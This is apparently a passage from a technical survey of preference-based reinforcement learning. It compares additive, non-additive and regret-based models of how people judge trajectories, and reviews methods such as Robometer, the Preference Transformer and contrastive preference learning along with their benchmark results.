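*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives each video a single score for how well it carries out a written instruction. It puts two videos' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, as developers do with the scores of language-model responses. The training videos come from programs that complete a simulated task, stop halfway or move at random, and the better performance wins without a person labelling the comparison. A video of the instructed task also beats a video of another task, even if the first shows only random movements and the second shows an expert performance. If both videos are of the wrong task,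 they tie.

The fitted model labels new pairs of clips rather than rewarding the agent directly. Existing preference-based methods then use the labels either to fit a reward model or to train the policy directly. On a button-pressing task, a method that fits a reward model succeeded 90% of the time with these labels, compared with 73% with a scripted teacher's labels. On a drawer-closing task, the same method improved from 49% to 65%, but one of the direct methods did no better than with the scripted teacher's labels. Liu and colleagues' model agreed with the scripted teacher on 93% and 96% of the labels in these two tasks, so it is unclear why its labels sometimes led to better policies. An additive reward model fitted to these labels can capture what the video model learned about order only as far as a sum of step rewards can express it.

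*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot to produce both comparisons and step rewards. The model, Robometer, builds on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Given an instruction and two eight-frame videos, it estimates which video shows the task done better. For the first video, it also estimates how much of the task is complete at each frame, from 0 to 1, and whether the robot has succeeded.

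The preference estimate is not a difference between two separate scores, because the network processes both videos before making it. Both videos have the same number of frames so that the network cannot use length as a clue to quality. Like Liu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues generate the comparisons without human labellers:

- A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task.
- A video that matches the instruction beats one that does not.
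- A video played forwards beats one in which part of the action runs backwards.

The last kind of comparison is a direct lesson in order, which a sum of separate frame scores cannot represent.

When Robometer is used to train a policy, it receives one video at a time, and its progress estimates serve as step rewards. The comparisons affect these estimates only indirectly, through the network that learns both tasks, but they still seem to help. Liang and colleagues tested how well the final progress estimates ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A version trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

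In a test on a real robot arm, training with Robometer's rewards increased the success rate from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes. RoboReward, a vision-language model trained to rate progress from 1 to 5, reached 55%. According to Liang and colleagues, it often gave the highest score when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. TOPReward, another recent method, asks an existing vision-language model whether the video completes the task and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Neither RoboReward nor TOPReward learns from comparisons between trajectories.

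Robometer's progress estimates depend on earlier frames. For example, the estimate falls if a robot drops the marker it was carrying. But an agent that maximises the sum of these estimates has a different goal from one that maximises the preference estimate. An attempt with progress estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has a higher sum than one with 0, 0 and 1, although only the second finishes the task. Rewarding the change in progress at each step would remove this mismatch, because the rewards would add up to the final estimate.

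### What can be proved

A best policy can still exist when the utility is non-additive. If a judge ranks policies by expected utility, a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantees that some reward function expresses the ranking, provided the reward can depend on the whole history. One such reward function is zero at every step before the last and equals the trajectory's utility at the last step.

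Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a best policy can exist even when no reward function expresses the goal. In one of their examples, a policy with any chance of causing a disaster, however small, ranks below every policy with none. In another, a second criterion only breaks ties on the first. A reward function cannot represent these goals exactly, because with one, a large enough gain on one criterion outweighs a small enough loss on another.

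Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough to guarantee a best policy. The judge must be able to rank any two distributions over trajectories without contradiction, and mixing the same third distribution into both must not reverse their ranking. For example, if B is at least as good as A, a coin toss between B and C must be at least as good as a coin toss between A and C. Without the second condition, there may be no best policy. The paper constructs a ranking in which the agent should avoid a certain action when viewed from the start but should take it after one particular opening, so no policy can be best from both points of view.

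*Dueling RL* bounds how many comparisons an agent needs when the utility is a weighted sum of d known features of the whole trajectory, with unknown weights. In each round, the algorithm estimates the weights from past comparisons and rules out policies that are clearly worse than others. From the rest, it picks the two whose difference in utility is most uncertain, runs them, and asks the judge which trajectory is better.

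The paper measures the total shortfall over T rounds relative to running the best policy every time. This shortfall is also called regret, but here the term refers to losses during learning, not the quality of a segment. If the environment's dynamics are known, the shortfall grows roughly in proportion to d√T, regardless of the number of states and actions. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. If the algorithm must also learn the dynamics, the bound gains terms that grow with the number of states and actions and the length of the episodes, but it still increases only with √T.

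The bound also includes a factor that grows with the largest possible difference between two utilities. The factor is about 22 if they can differ by 3 points and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. It grows because a large difference makes the outcome of a comparison nearly certain, and such comparisons provide little information about the size of the difference.

Two features, the highest and the last step score, would be enough to describe a peak-end judge if the step scores were already known. Deep methods have to learn those scores, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also limits only the number of comparisons, not the computation. The algorithm has to search through policies that depend on the whole history, and the number of these policies grows faster than exponentially with the length of the episode.

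Drago and colleagues drop the assumption that the judge can compare every pair of trajectories. One trajectory may be faster and another safer, and the judge may be unable to say which is better. Representing such preferences requires scoring each trajectory with a list of numbers instead of a single one. One trajectory is then better than another if it scores at least as high on every number and higher on at least one. They prove that finding the shortest list that reproduces the judge's preferences is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They also give a reasonably fast way to construct a longer list, but its running time depends on the number of trajectories, which can be enormous. The NP-hardness result applies to representing the preferences, not to finding a good policy afterwards.

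They also bound how much an agent can lose by replacing a utility with a sum of Markovian step rewards, which may differ from one time step to the next. Let η be the squared difference between the utility and the sum, added up over all trajectories. For a single utility, the loss from optimizing the step rewards instead is at most 2√η. This is because each trajectory's score is off by at most √η, so any policy's average score is too, and comparing two policies can double the error.

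This guarantee can be very loose. In a two-step version of the key-and-treasure task, the agent chooses whether to collect the key, then whether to enter the treasure zone. The utility is 1 if it does both and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting sum gives 0.75 for doing both, 0.25 for doing only one and −0.25 for doing neither. Each of the four trajectories is off by 0.25, so η is 0.25 and the guarantee allows a loss of 1, the entire range of the utility. But an agent that maximises the sum still collects the key and enters the treasure zone, so its actual loss is 0.

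The error would show in a harder choice, such as one between getting only the key for certain and taking a gamble with a 40% chance of doing both and a 60% chance of doing neither. The sum is higher for the certain key (0.25 against 0.15), but the true utility is 0 for the key and 0.4 for the gamble.

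## Do agents do better when human labels are fitted with such models?

Some researchers found that non-additive models produce much better agents from human labels, while others found little or no difference. The results seem to depend at least as much on how well researchers implement the additive model as on how people judge trajectories.

### The Preference Transformer with human labels

Kim and colleagues tested the Preference Transformer on 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, four for each of three kinds of task. In the maze tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged or two-legged robot has to move forward without wasting energy. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm has to lift a cube or put a can in a bin.

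The researchers labelled the clips themselves, comparing between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset. They fitted three models to the same labels: an additive network, a recurrent network based on Early and colleagues' design, and the Preference Transformer. They then used Implicit Q-Learning to train agents offline, using only the recorded behaviour. For comparison, they also trained agents on the true task reward with the same algorithm.

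The table shows scores averaged over eight runs per dataset. In the mazes and locomotion, a random agent would score 0 and an expert 100. The manipulation scores are success rates in per cent.

| | Additive | Recurrent | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Locomotion | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Manipulation | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

The averages don't show how much the results differ between datasets. On one dataset for the one-legged robot, the additive model scored 12 and the transformer 85, a gap that accounts for about six-sevenths of the transformer's lead in locomotion. With the two-legged robot, all three models scored within six points of each other. In manipulation, the transformer's two-point lead is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

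The recurrent model's results make it doubtful that the transformer did well simply because it took history into account. The recurrent model does so too, but it scored only four points higher than the additive model in the mazes and four points lower in manipulation. Its gain in the mazes came almost entirely from one dataset, where it scored 63 and the additive model 31, and it did worse than the additive model in both large mazes. Since the transformer and the recurrent model can in principle represent the same rules for these clips, the gap between them probably has more to do with how easily each network learns than with how people judge.

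Kim and colleagues did not test a transformer without importance weights, so their results cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of history. The closest available comparison is with *PrefMMT*, the transformer that adds up its rewards without separate weights. Zhao and colleagues fitted it to 100 human labels per task and report that it did better than the Preference Transformer. This suggests that a transformer can do well without the weights, but *PrefMMT* also processes states and actions separately, which may be why it did better.

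In another experiment, Kim and colleagues also gave the policy the reward predicted for the previous step. A policy trained on history-dependent rewards should benefit from memory, but the transformer's average score fell from 49 to 38 in the mazes and from 84 to 77 in locomotion. The recurrent model's scores also fell. Kim and colleagues suspect the algorithm's settings, which its designers had tuned for policies that observe only the current state. A single past reward also gives the policy very little memory.

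The researchers again acted as judges to compare the maze agents, watching pairs of trajectories without knowing which model had trained which agent. They skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. Over 40 trials, they preferred the agents trained with the transformer to those trained with either of the other models. This shows which agents they liked, but not how they combined the moments of a trajectory into a judgment.

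The double backflip is the clearest case where history mattered. The one-legged robot learned it from 300 human labels, collected in three rounds of 100, while an agent trained with an additive model did not. This shows that some tasks need a memory, but it doesn't show that people do something other than add up rewards when the state already contains everything relevant.

### What scripted teachers can test

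Researchers often replace people with scripted teachers, programs that label clips using a known reward function. Lee and colleagues built the *B-Pref* tests around such teachers because collecting human labels would make it too slow to try out many algorithms. They also wanted to score the trained agents directly with the teacher's reward function, which they couldn't do with human teachers, whose true reward functions are unknown.

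The basic teacher adds up the true rewards in each clip and always picks the clip with the higher total. The other teachers each change one thing:

- **Noisy:** chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picks the clip with the lower total.
- **Error-prone:** gives the wrong answer one time in ten.
- **Short-sighted:** gives earlier steps less weight, as described earlier. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about two-thirds of the weight.
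- **Tie-calling:** calls two clips equal if their totals are close.
- **Skipping:** refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough reward.

Later work reuses these teachers. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy labels, specifies that the tie-calling teacher calls a tie when two clips' total rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, over the length of a clip. If the policy earns 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, two 50-step clips are tied when their totals differ by less than 2.5 points. The teacher therefore becomes less sensitive to small differences as the agent improves.

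Lee and colleagues tested two additive methods on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both methods usually did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often poorly with the noisy and error-prone teachers. On the harder walking task, the teacher that called ties and the one that skipped comparisons were more useful than the basic teacher, even though the basic teacher always picked the clip with the higher total reward.

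These tests cannot show whether a non-additive model describes people better. Every teacher except the short-sighted one bases its answers on plain sums, so the additive model is correct for them by design. If a non-additive model produces better agents with these teachers, it must do so for some reason other than describing the teacher better, and a model that produces worse agents might still describe people well.

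The short-sighted teacher uses unequal weights, but they are fixed regardless of what happens in the clip. A teacher could be programmed to follow the peak-end rule, but this would only test whether a model can learn the rule, not whether people use it.

Scripted labels are more useful as a control. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with a teacher that always picked the clip with the higher total reward. The last two columns show the transformer's lead over the additive model with each kind of label.

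| | Additive | Recurrent | Transformer | Lead with scripted labels | Lead with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 26 | 39 | 50 | 23.7 | 29.2 |
| Locomotion | 80 | 86 | 80 | 0.5 | 21.3 |
| Manipulation | 77 | 73 | 78 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

In the mazes, the transformer's lead was still about four-fifths as large as with human labels when the judge simply added up rewards, so its success there is not good evidence that people judge trajectories differently. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to produce rewards that are easier to learn from. In one maze, for example, its rewards rose as the robot got closer to the goal, which gives an agent more guidance than a reward received only on arrival.

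The locomotion results look like better evidence for non-additive judgement, because the transformer led only with human labels. However, most of that lead came from the dataset on which the additive model scored 12. If the additive model failed there for some other reason, such as poor tuning, the lead is weak evidence of how the labellers judged.

Kim and colleagues also compared the scripted teacher's labels with the human labels and found high rates of disagreement in all the tasks. In one pair of maze clips, the scripted teacher preferred the robot closer to the goal, although it had flipped over, while the human judge preferred the other robot. In another pair, the scripted teacher ignored a two-legged robot's fall.

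These disagreements show that scripted teachers are poor substitutes for people, but they don't show that people's judgements are non-additive. In the maze example, the task reward leaves out something the person cared about. If a designer added a penalty for every step the robot spends on its back, the clip the person preferred would have the higher total reward.

### Stronger additive models

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, fitted their own carefully tuned additive model to Kim and colleagues' human labels for locomotion and manipulation, and used the same algorithm to train the agents. They also tested a new method with no separate reward network. It trains the network that estimates the long-term value of each action, and calculates the reward for each step as that value minus the discounted value of the next state. It scores a clip by adding up these rewards,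 so this model is additive too.

| | Additive, Kim and colleagues | Additive, Hejna and Sadigh | New method | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 62 | 88 | 79 | 84 |
| Manipulation | 73 | 80 | 79 | 75 |

The tuned additive model did slightly better than the transformer in both kinds of task. On the dataset where Kim and colleagues' additive model had scored 12, the tuned one scored 70, although its results still varied widely between runs. Both models were trained on the same labels, so the way people judged the clips cannot explain the original model's low score. Hejna and Sadigh also found, in a test with scripted labels, that an additive model produced worse agents when they trained its reward network for too little or too much time.

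The comparison is not perfectly even. Hejna and Sadigh took the transformer's scores from the original study and did not retune the model. They also trained their additive models on shorter pieces cut from the labelled clips, which does not work for models that need the clip's history. Without this technique, their new method scored only one to four points lower on four datasets, so the technique probably explains little of the 26-point improvement in locomotion. They did not test the mazes, where the transformer's original lead was largest.

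*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) did include the mazes, and it used labels from about 100 paid workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. With Implicit Q-Learning, the additive model and the paper's version of the Preference Transformer gave similar results in most areas. In locomotion, the average scores over three runs per dataset were 73 for the additive model and 69 for the transformer. In the mazes, both averaged 56. In tasks with a robot hand, the additive model averaged 49 and the transformer 54, and most of that difference came from one dataset in which the hand hammers a nail.

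On the four maze datasets that Kim and colleagues had used, the additive model averaged 52 and the transformer 51, whereas Kim and colleagues' additive model had scored only 20. The labels were different this time, but the additive model also scored much higher with scripted labels than it had in the earlier study (58 rather than 26), which again suggests that the original additive model was weak. One difference is that Yuan, Hao and colleagues used three networks and limited the size of their outputs to make the fitting more stable.

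They also trained agents with two other offline algorithms. The table shows the transformer's average score minus the additive model's, with the result for scripted labels in brackets.

| Algorithm | Locomotion | Mazes | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-Learning | −4 (−4) | 0 (−1) | +5 (+2) |
| Conservative Q-Learning | +6 (+1) | +13 (+16) | +2 (−1) |
| TD3BC | +20 (−11) | +2 (−7) | +4 (+3) |

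Yuan, Hao and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, and suggest that this is because it captures key events in the way people do. The table gives this explanation some support, since in seven of the nine cases the transformer did better relative to the additive model when the labels came from people than when they came from sums.

However, all three algorithms used the same human labels. If the transformer described the workers' judgements better, it would do so whichever algorithm trained the agent, yet its lead in locomotion ranged from −4 to +20 across the algorithms. Its largest lead in the mazes was about as large with scripted labels as with human ones. Human labels also contain mistakes and reflect things that the task reward leaves out. A transformer might cope better with these differences even if every worker judged a clip by adding up how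 good each moment was.

The newer transformers have larger reported advantages. Yuan, Wang and colleagues compared *PrefMMT* and *PrefMoE*, their version with four experts, with an additive model. They used the crowd labels from *Uni-RLHF* for locomotion and the mazes, and labels from ten people for manipulation. Over five runs per task, the averages were:

| | Additive | *PrefMMT* | *PrefMoE* |
|---|---|---|---|
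| Locomotion | 61 | 77 | 84 |
| Mazes | 26 | 49 | 55 |
| Manipulation | 63 | 73 | 75 |

The additive model did best in one of the five manipulation tasks, closing a window, with 75% success compared with 74% for both transformers. Yuan, Wang and colleagues attribute this to a fixed sequence of movements that leaves labellers little to disagree about.

The results for locomotion and the mazes are hard to reconcile with those in *Uni-RLHF*, even though both teams used the same collection of crowd labels and trained agents with Implicit Q-Learning. The next table compares their averages on the six locomotion datasets and two mazes that both tested.

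| Team | Model | Locomotion | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Hao and colleagues | Additive | 81 | 61 |
| Yuan, Hao and colleagues | Preference Transformer | 72 | 55 |
| Yuan, Wang and colleagues | Additive | 61 | 26 |
| Yuan, Wang and colleagues | *PrefMMT* | 77 | 49 |
| Yuan, Wang and colleagues | *PrefMoE* | 84 | 55 |

The first team's additive model did better than *PrefMMT* in both kinds of task, and better than *PrefMoE* in the mazes. In the large maze, one additive model scored 50 and the other 6. The teams may have used different numbers of labels or different settings, so the table does not allow a fair comparison of the models. But the gap between the two additive models is larger than the gap between the additive model and the Preference Transformer in the first study, or between the additive model and *PrefMMT* in the second locomotion comparison. A transformer's lead over a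 single additive baseline is therefore weak evidence that the transformer is better. The successes of *PrefMMT* and *PrefMoE* are also not independent, because the two teams share several members.

Part of the advantage may also come from handling errors and disagreements in the labels. Yuan, Wang and colleagues adapted *RIME*, which filters out suspicious labels, to work with a fixed set of labels and an additive model. On locomotion tasks, this raised the additive model's average from 61 to 67, closing about two-fifths of the gap to *PrefMMT*.

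When the researchers reversed a further 30% of the labels, the filtered additive model overtook *PrefMMT*, scoring 60 points to its 57, but *PrefMoE* stayed ahead of both. *PrefMMT* also did worse as the number of labellers grew from 10 to 100 with the total number of labels fixed, while *PrefMoE* was hardly affected. With a large and varied group of labellers, handling conflicting labels can matter as much as modelling how each person combines the moments in a trajectory.

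### Why better agents are weak evidence about people

A non-additive model can help an agent even if the judge adds up rewards perfectly. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble. The gamble leads to a good state one time in ten and to a bad state otherwise, so the safe action is better on average. The judge always prefers the clip with more true reward.

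Suppose the labelled clips happen to include too many lucky gambles. In the example, a lucky gamble beats the safe action twice, and the safe action beats an unlucky gamble once. The additive model spreads the credit for each win over the whole clip, so it tends to wrongly give the gamble itself a higher reward than the safe action. An agent that planned ahead well might still avoid the gamble, because it would also count the low reward of the bad state.

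Gao, Fang and colleagues let each step's reward depend on what happens in the following steps, so the gamble can have a high reward when the good state follows and a low one when the bad state follows. Before training the policy, they average these rewards over the possible futures, which they estimate from a large set of unlabelled recordings. If the gamble succeeds 10% of the time and is worth 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, its average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The improvement comes from better information about how often the gamble succeeds, not from a better model of how the person judges trajectories.

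Even with the same description of the human judge, an agent's score can change with how the model turns whole-clip labels into step rewards and how an algorithm turns those rewards into a policy. The Preference Transformer's importance weights are not used directly to train the policy, so an agent's good performance does not directly test whether those weights are right.

The scores are also a poor measure of what the labellers wanted, because researchers in most of these experiments scored the agents with the programmed task reward, which is a sum of step rewards. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which tests the Preference Transformer and other methods on human labels with added errors, defends this practice by arguing that the labellers' instructions closely match the task reward. For example, both favour speed and stability for the one-legged robot.

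However, an agent's score does not exactly match what human labellers prefer. Kim and colleagues told labellers to mark down a one-legged robot that landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further than the other one. An agent that learned this preference perfectly might give up speed for a steadier landing and score lower. In five Atari games, Yuan, Hao and colleagues found that agents trained on crowd labels scored higher than agents trained on scripted labels, although the scripted labels came from the same reward function that determined the scores. Both groups of agents used an ordinary network without a memory to predict rewards, so human labels can be more useful than scripted ones even without a non-additive model.

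The instructions also limit what we can learn from the labels about people's natural judgements. Kim and colleagues' labellers had to follow rules about falls, direction and distance. Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed their workers five examples labelled by experts, and discarded labels from workers who disagreed with the experts too often. In a driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%. They make sense for training a good driver, but they also remove some of the differences in judgement that a model of people would need to explain.

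For the same reasons, a tie between an additive model and a transformer does not show that people add up rewards. With short clips of equal length, a labeller who judged clips by their total reward and one who judged them by their worst moment would often make the same choice.

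## Do people judge what happened in a clip, or where it leads?

If a non-additive model is right, the sum fails because of how people combine the moments inside a clip. Another explanation is that people add up those moments well enough but also consider what will happen next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, so it has lost no reward. The other starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would probably prefer the second.

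This explanation drops only the last of the additive model's five assumptions, that nothing outside the clip matters. Moments can still be independent and count equally, as long as the judge scores each one partly by its consequences.

### Value, advantage and regret

The value of a state, V\*(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it always acts as well as possible. Q\*(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The advantage of the action is the difference between them:

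A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip adds up the shortfalls:

regret = −[A\*(s₁, a₁) + A\*(s₂, a₂) + … + A\*(sₖ, aₖ)]

Knox and colleagues propose replacing partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret, so that less regret is better.

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. One clip shows the agent taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

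| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the last state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

A step towards the goal has a reward of −1 but shortens the remaining path by one step, so its regret is 0. A step away also has a reward of −1 but lengthens the remaining path by one step, so its regret is 2. The two clips have the same partial return, so the partial return model predicts that the judge will pick each half the time. The regret model predicts that the judge will pick the first clip with probability 0.98.

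When nothing is random, the values of the states in between cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(first state) − [partial return + V\*(last state)]

If both clips also start in the same state and run until the task is over, the two models make the same predictions, because the starting states have equal value and the final states have zero value. This is one reason the debate matters less for language models. Developers usually treat a whole response as a single decision, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that this effectively removes the difference between the models.

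When outcomes are random, regret judges the decision and ignores the luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 500, so buying it loses 0.5 on average. The regret of buying is 0.5 even in a clip where the ticket wins, and the model predicts that 62% of judges would still prefer a clip in which the agent keeps its money. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who also trained people to follow particular preference models, distinguish regret from the change in expected return:

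change in expected return = partial return + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state)

For the winning ticket, the change in expected return is 499, so nearly every judge would prefer the clip with the ticket. In a deterministic task, the change in expected return equals negative regret, so no experiment in such a task can distinguish the two.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested regret against partial return with a simulated delivery van on a deterministic ten-by-ten grid. Each move has a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin adds 1 to the reward for a move, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gives −50, and either ends the episode.

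People recruited online first learned these rewards as amounts of money and practised driving the van. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long. Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

Because the researchers knew the rewards, they could calculate each clip's partial return and the values of its first and last states. They compared pairs with the same difference in partial return to see whether the state values mattered separately. In both groups with enough data, subjects tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. If subjects had considered only partial return, there should have been no such correlation.

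The researchers also measured how well each model predicted preferences held back from fitting. The third column converts the average loss into the typical probability the model gave to a subject's answer.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Fitted combination | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted them very well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because subjects could call two clips equal, and every model has a loss of at least 0.69 on such an answer. The researchers also chose many pairs on which the models disagree. This makes the comparison more sensitive, but the models would presumably differ less on an ordinary set of clips.

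The last row of the table is a model that can give any weight to partial return and to the values of the first and last states. Relative to a weight of 1 for partial return, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the last state and −0.53 for the first. Regret requires these weights to be 1 and −1. The subjects therefore gave almost full weight to where the van ended up but only about half to where it started, so they only partly corrected for the head start when one van began much closer to the destination.

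The researchers gave the subjects a goal for the van, which made it possible to calculate regret exactly. The experiment therefore shows how people apply a goal they have been given rather than work out their own. The subjects may also have looked ahead more than ordinary labellers do, because the instructions asked them to think about the van's overall financial outcome and they had practised on whole episodes. However, Knox and colleagues designed the grid so that bad moves would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to find. This works against the regret model, which assumes that judges can recognise the best actions.

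Knox and colleagues also used each model to learn a reward function from the human preferences and worked out the best policy for it. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often, although the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest sets.

### What the labels can reveal

The partial return model did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. When they left out pairs in which a clip ended early, its policy scored −12.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The regret model's policy still scored 0.999.

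This happens because a constant added to every step reward cancels out when equally long clips are compared, as in the 2017 method, but can change which policy is best. In the example with the goal five steps away, suppose we add 2 to every step reward, changing it from -1 to 1. The two clips still tie, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal for as long as possible instead of reaching it as soon as possible.

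If the agent gets no reward after the end, clips that end early fix the level of the rewards. Suppose an agent finishes after one step in one clip and after three in another. If each step gives a reward of −1, the totals are −1 and −3 and the judge should prefer the quick finish, but if each step gives 1, the totals are 1 and 3 and the judge should prefer the slow one. The judge's choice therefore shows whether an extra step is good or bad.

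Researchers can also avoid the problem by making every episode equally long, since a constant then adds the same amount to every policy's total. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why fixed-length episodes are so common. They advise researchers who use them to explain what they are assuming about the best policy.

The regret model does not have this problem because regret depends on which policy is best. If each step earned 1, stepping towards the goal would be the mistake, so the model would predict the opposite choice.

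Knox and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited choices from a judge who follows it would determine the best policies. Their proof that the regret model is identifiable uses the fact that a clip has zero regret only if every action in it is a best action. The judge ranks these clips highest, so the ranking shows which actions are best in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the ranking must therefore have the same best policies. The proof holds whether or not the judge makes random errors.

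Preferences based on partial return do not always identify the reward function. Besides the problem with constants, identification can fail when the judge never makes errors, because the choices then show only the order of the outcomes and not the gaps between them. Regret avoids this problem too. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance. A judge who follows regret would prefer the gamble, even in a clip where it loses, but would prefer the safe action if the win were worth only 9.

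Choices based on partial return can also fail to reveal the discount factor, which can change the best policy. A single-step clip has the same partial return whatever the discount factor is, so choices between such clips contain no information about how much the judge discounts the future.

These theorems describe what researchers could learn from judges who follow each model. They are a reason to hope that people judge by regret, but not evidence that they do. In simulations on 100 random grids, each model learned from preferences generated by a program that followed the same model. With 30 preferences, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy in 83 grids, and the partial return model did so in 73. But when Knox and colleagues trained each model on preferences generated by the other, the regret model did worse than the partial return model. So wrongly assuming that judges follow regret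 may do more harm than wrongly assuming that they follow partial return.

### Training a policy from regret

Regret is hard to learn from because it depends on the best policy, which changes whenever the learner adjusts the reward function. Knox and colleagues computed the policies for 70 reward functions in advance and used them to approximate the values. This approach is manageable in a grid world with six reward features, but much harder in a task that needs a deep network.

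Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid calculating values altogether. They assume that the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, so the best policy takes every action sometimes, but takes worse actions less often. For such a policy,

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

where π\*(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. The regret model therefore needs only the probabilities of the actions in each clip, so the learner can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, like the direct methods described earlier.

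In the example with the goal five steps away, suppose α is 1 and the agent can only step towards the goal or away from it. A policy that steps towards the goal 88% of the time predicts a probability of 0.98 for the first clip, because each step contributes log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, to the difference between the clips.

Fitting the advantages directly would be harder, because an arbitrary set of numbers may not be the advantages of any reward function. Action probabilities avoid this problem because they must add up to one in every state. Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy learned this way is the best policy for some reward function. They also prove that, with unlimited choices from a judge who compares clips by regret, it is the best policy for the judge's own reward function.

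With limited data, many policies fit the choices equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has tried. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

The method was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program that labelled clips by their estimated regret. When the policies received the positions of the arm and objects, and each clip appeared in only one comparison, the method did better in five of the six tasks than its rivals, which included an additive reward model combined with Implicit Q-Learning. When the policies received images instead, the method and the additive model did about equally well on most tasks, but the method trained 1.6 times as fast. Since the labels came from the regret model, these results show that the method works when its assumption is true.

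Hejna and colleagues also used human labels from Kim and colleagues' study of the Preference Transformer, with mixed results:

| Recordings | Additive | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, including an expert | 89 | 87 | 109 |
| One-legged robot, from training | 60 | 79 | 72 |
| Two-legged robot, including an expert | 100 | 110 | 109 |
| Two-legged robot, from training | 72 | 77 | 48 |

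Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels behind the score of 48 may not follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. The experiment also isn't a clean test of the regret model, because the scores depend partly on another network. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 human labels, so the researchers first trained this network to predict the human choices from whole clips, and then used it to label many more pairs.

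Direct preference optimization is a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. It is a special case of contrastive preference learning in which both clips are single steps from the same starting state. For longer tasks, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) justifies using contrastive preference learning by arguing that partial return describes people's preferences poorly and that reinforcement learning on a fitted reward is computationally difficult.

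### When the judge is wrong about the world

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model assumes the judge understands the environment and knows the best policy. People often want an AI system because they don't know the best way to do something.

They illustrate the problem with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Suppose the robot starts in the second cell from the left in a row of six, and the treasure is in the last cell on the right. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the treasure gives 10. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to the edge. In clip B, it takes two steps right. One judge knows that the left edge is a dead end, while another wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

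| | Clip A | Clip B | Probability that the judge picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Future reward, according to the first judge | 5 | 8 | |
| Partial return plus future reward | 4 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Future reward, according to the second judge | 9 | 8 | |
| Partial return plus future reward | 8 | 6 | 0.88 |

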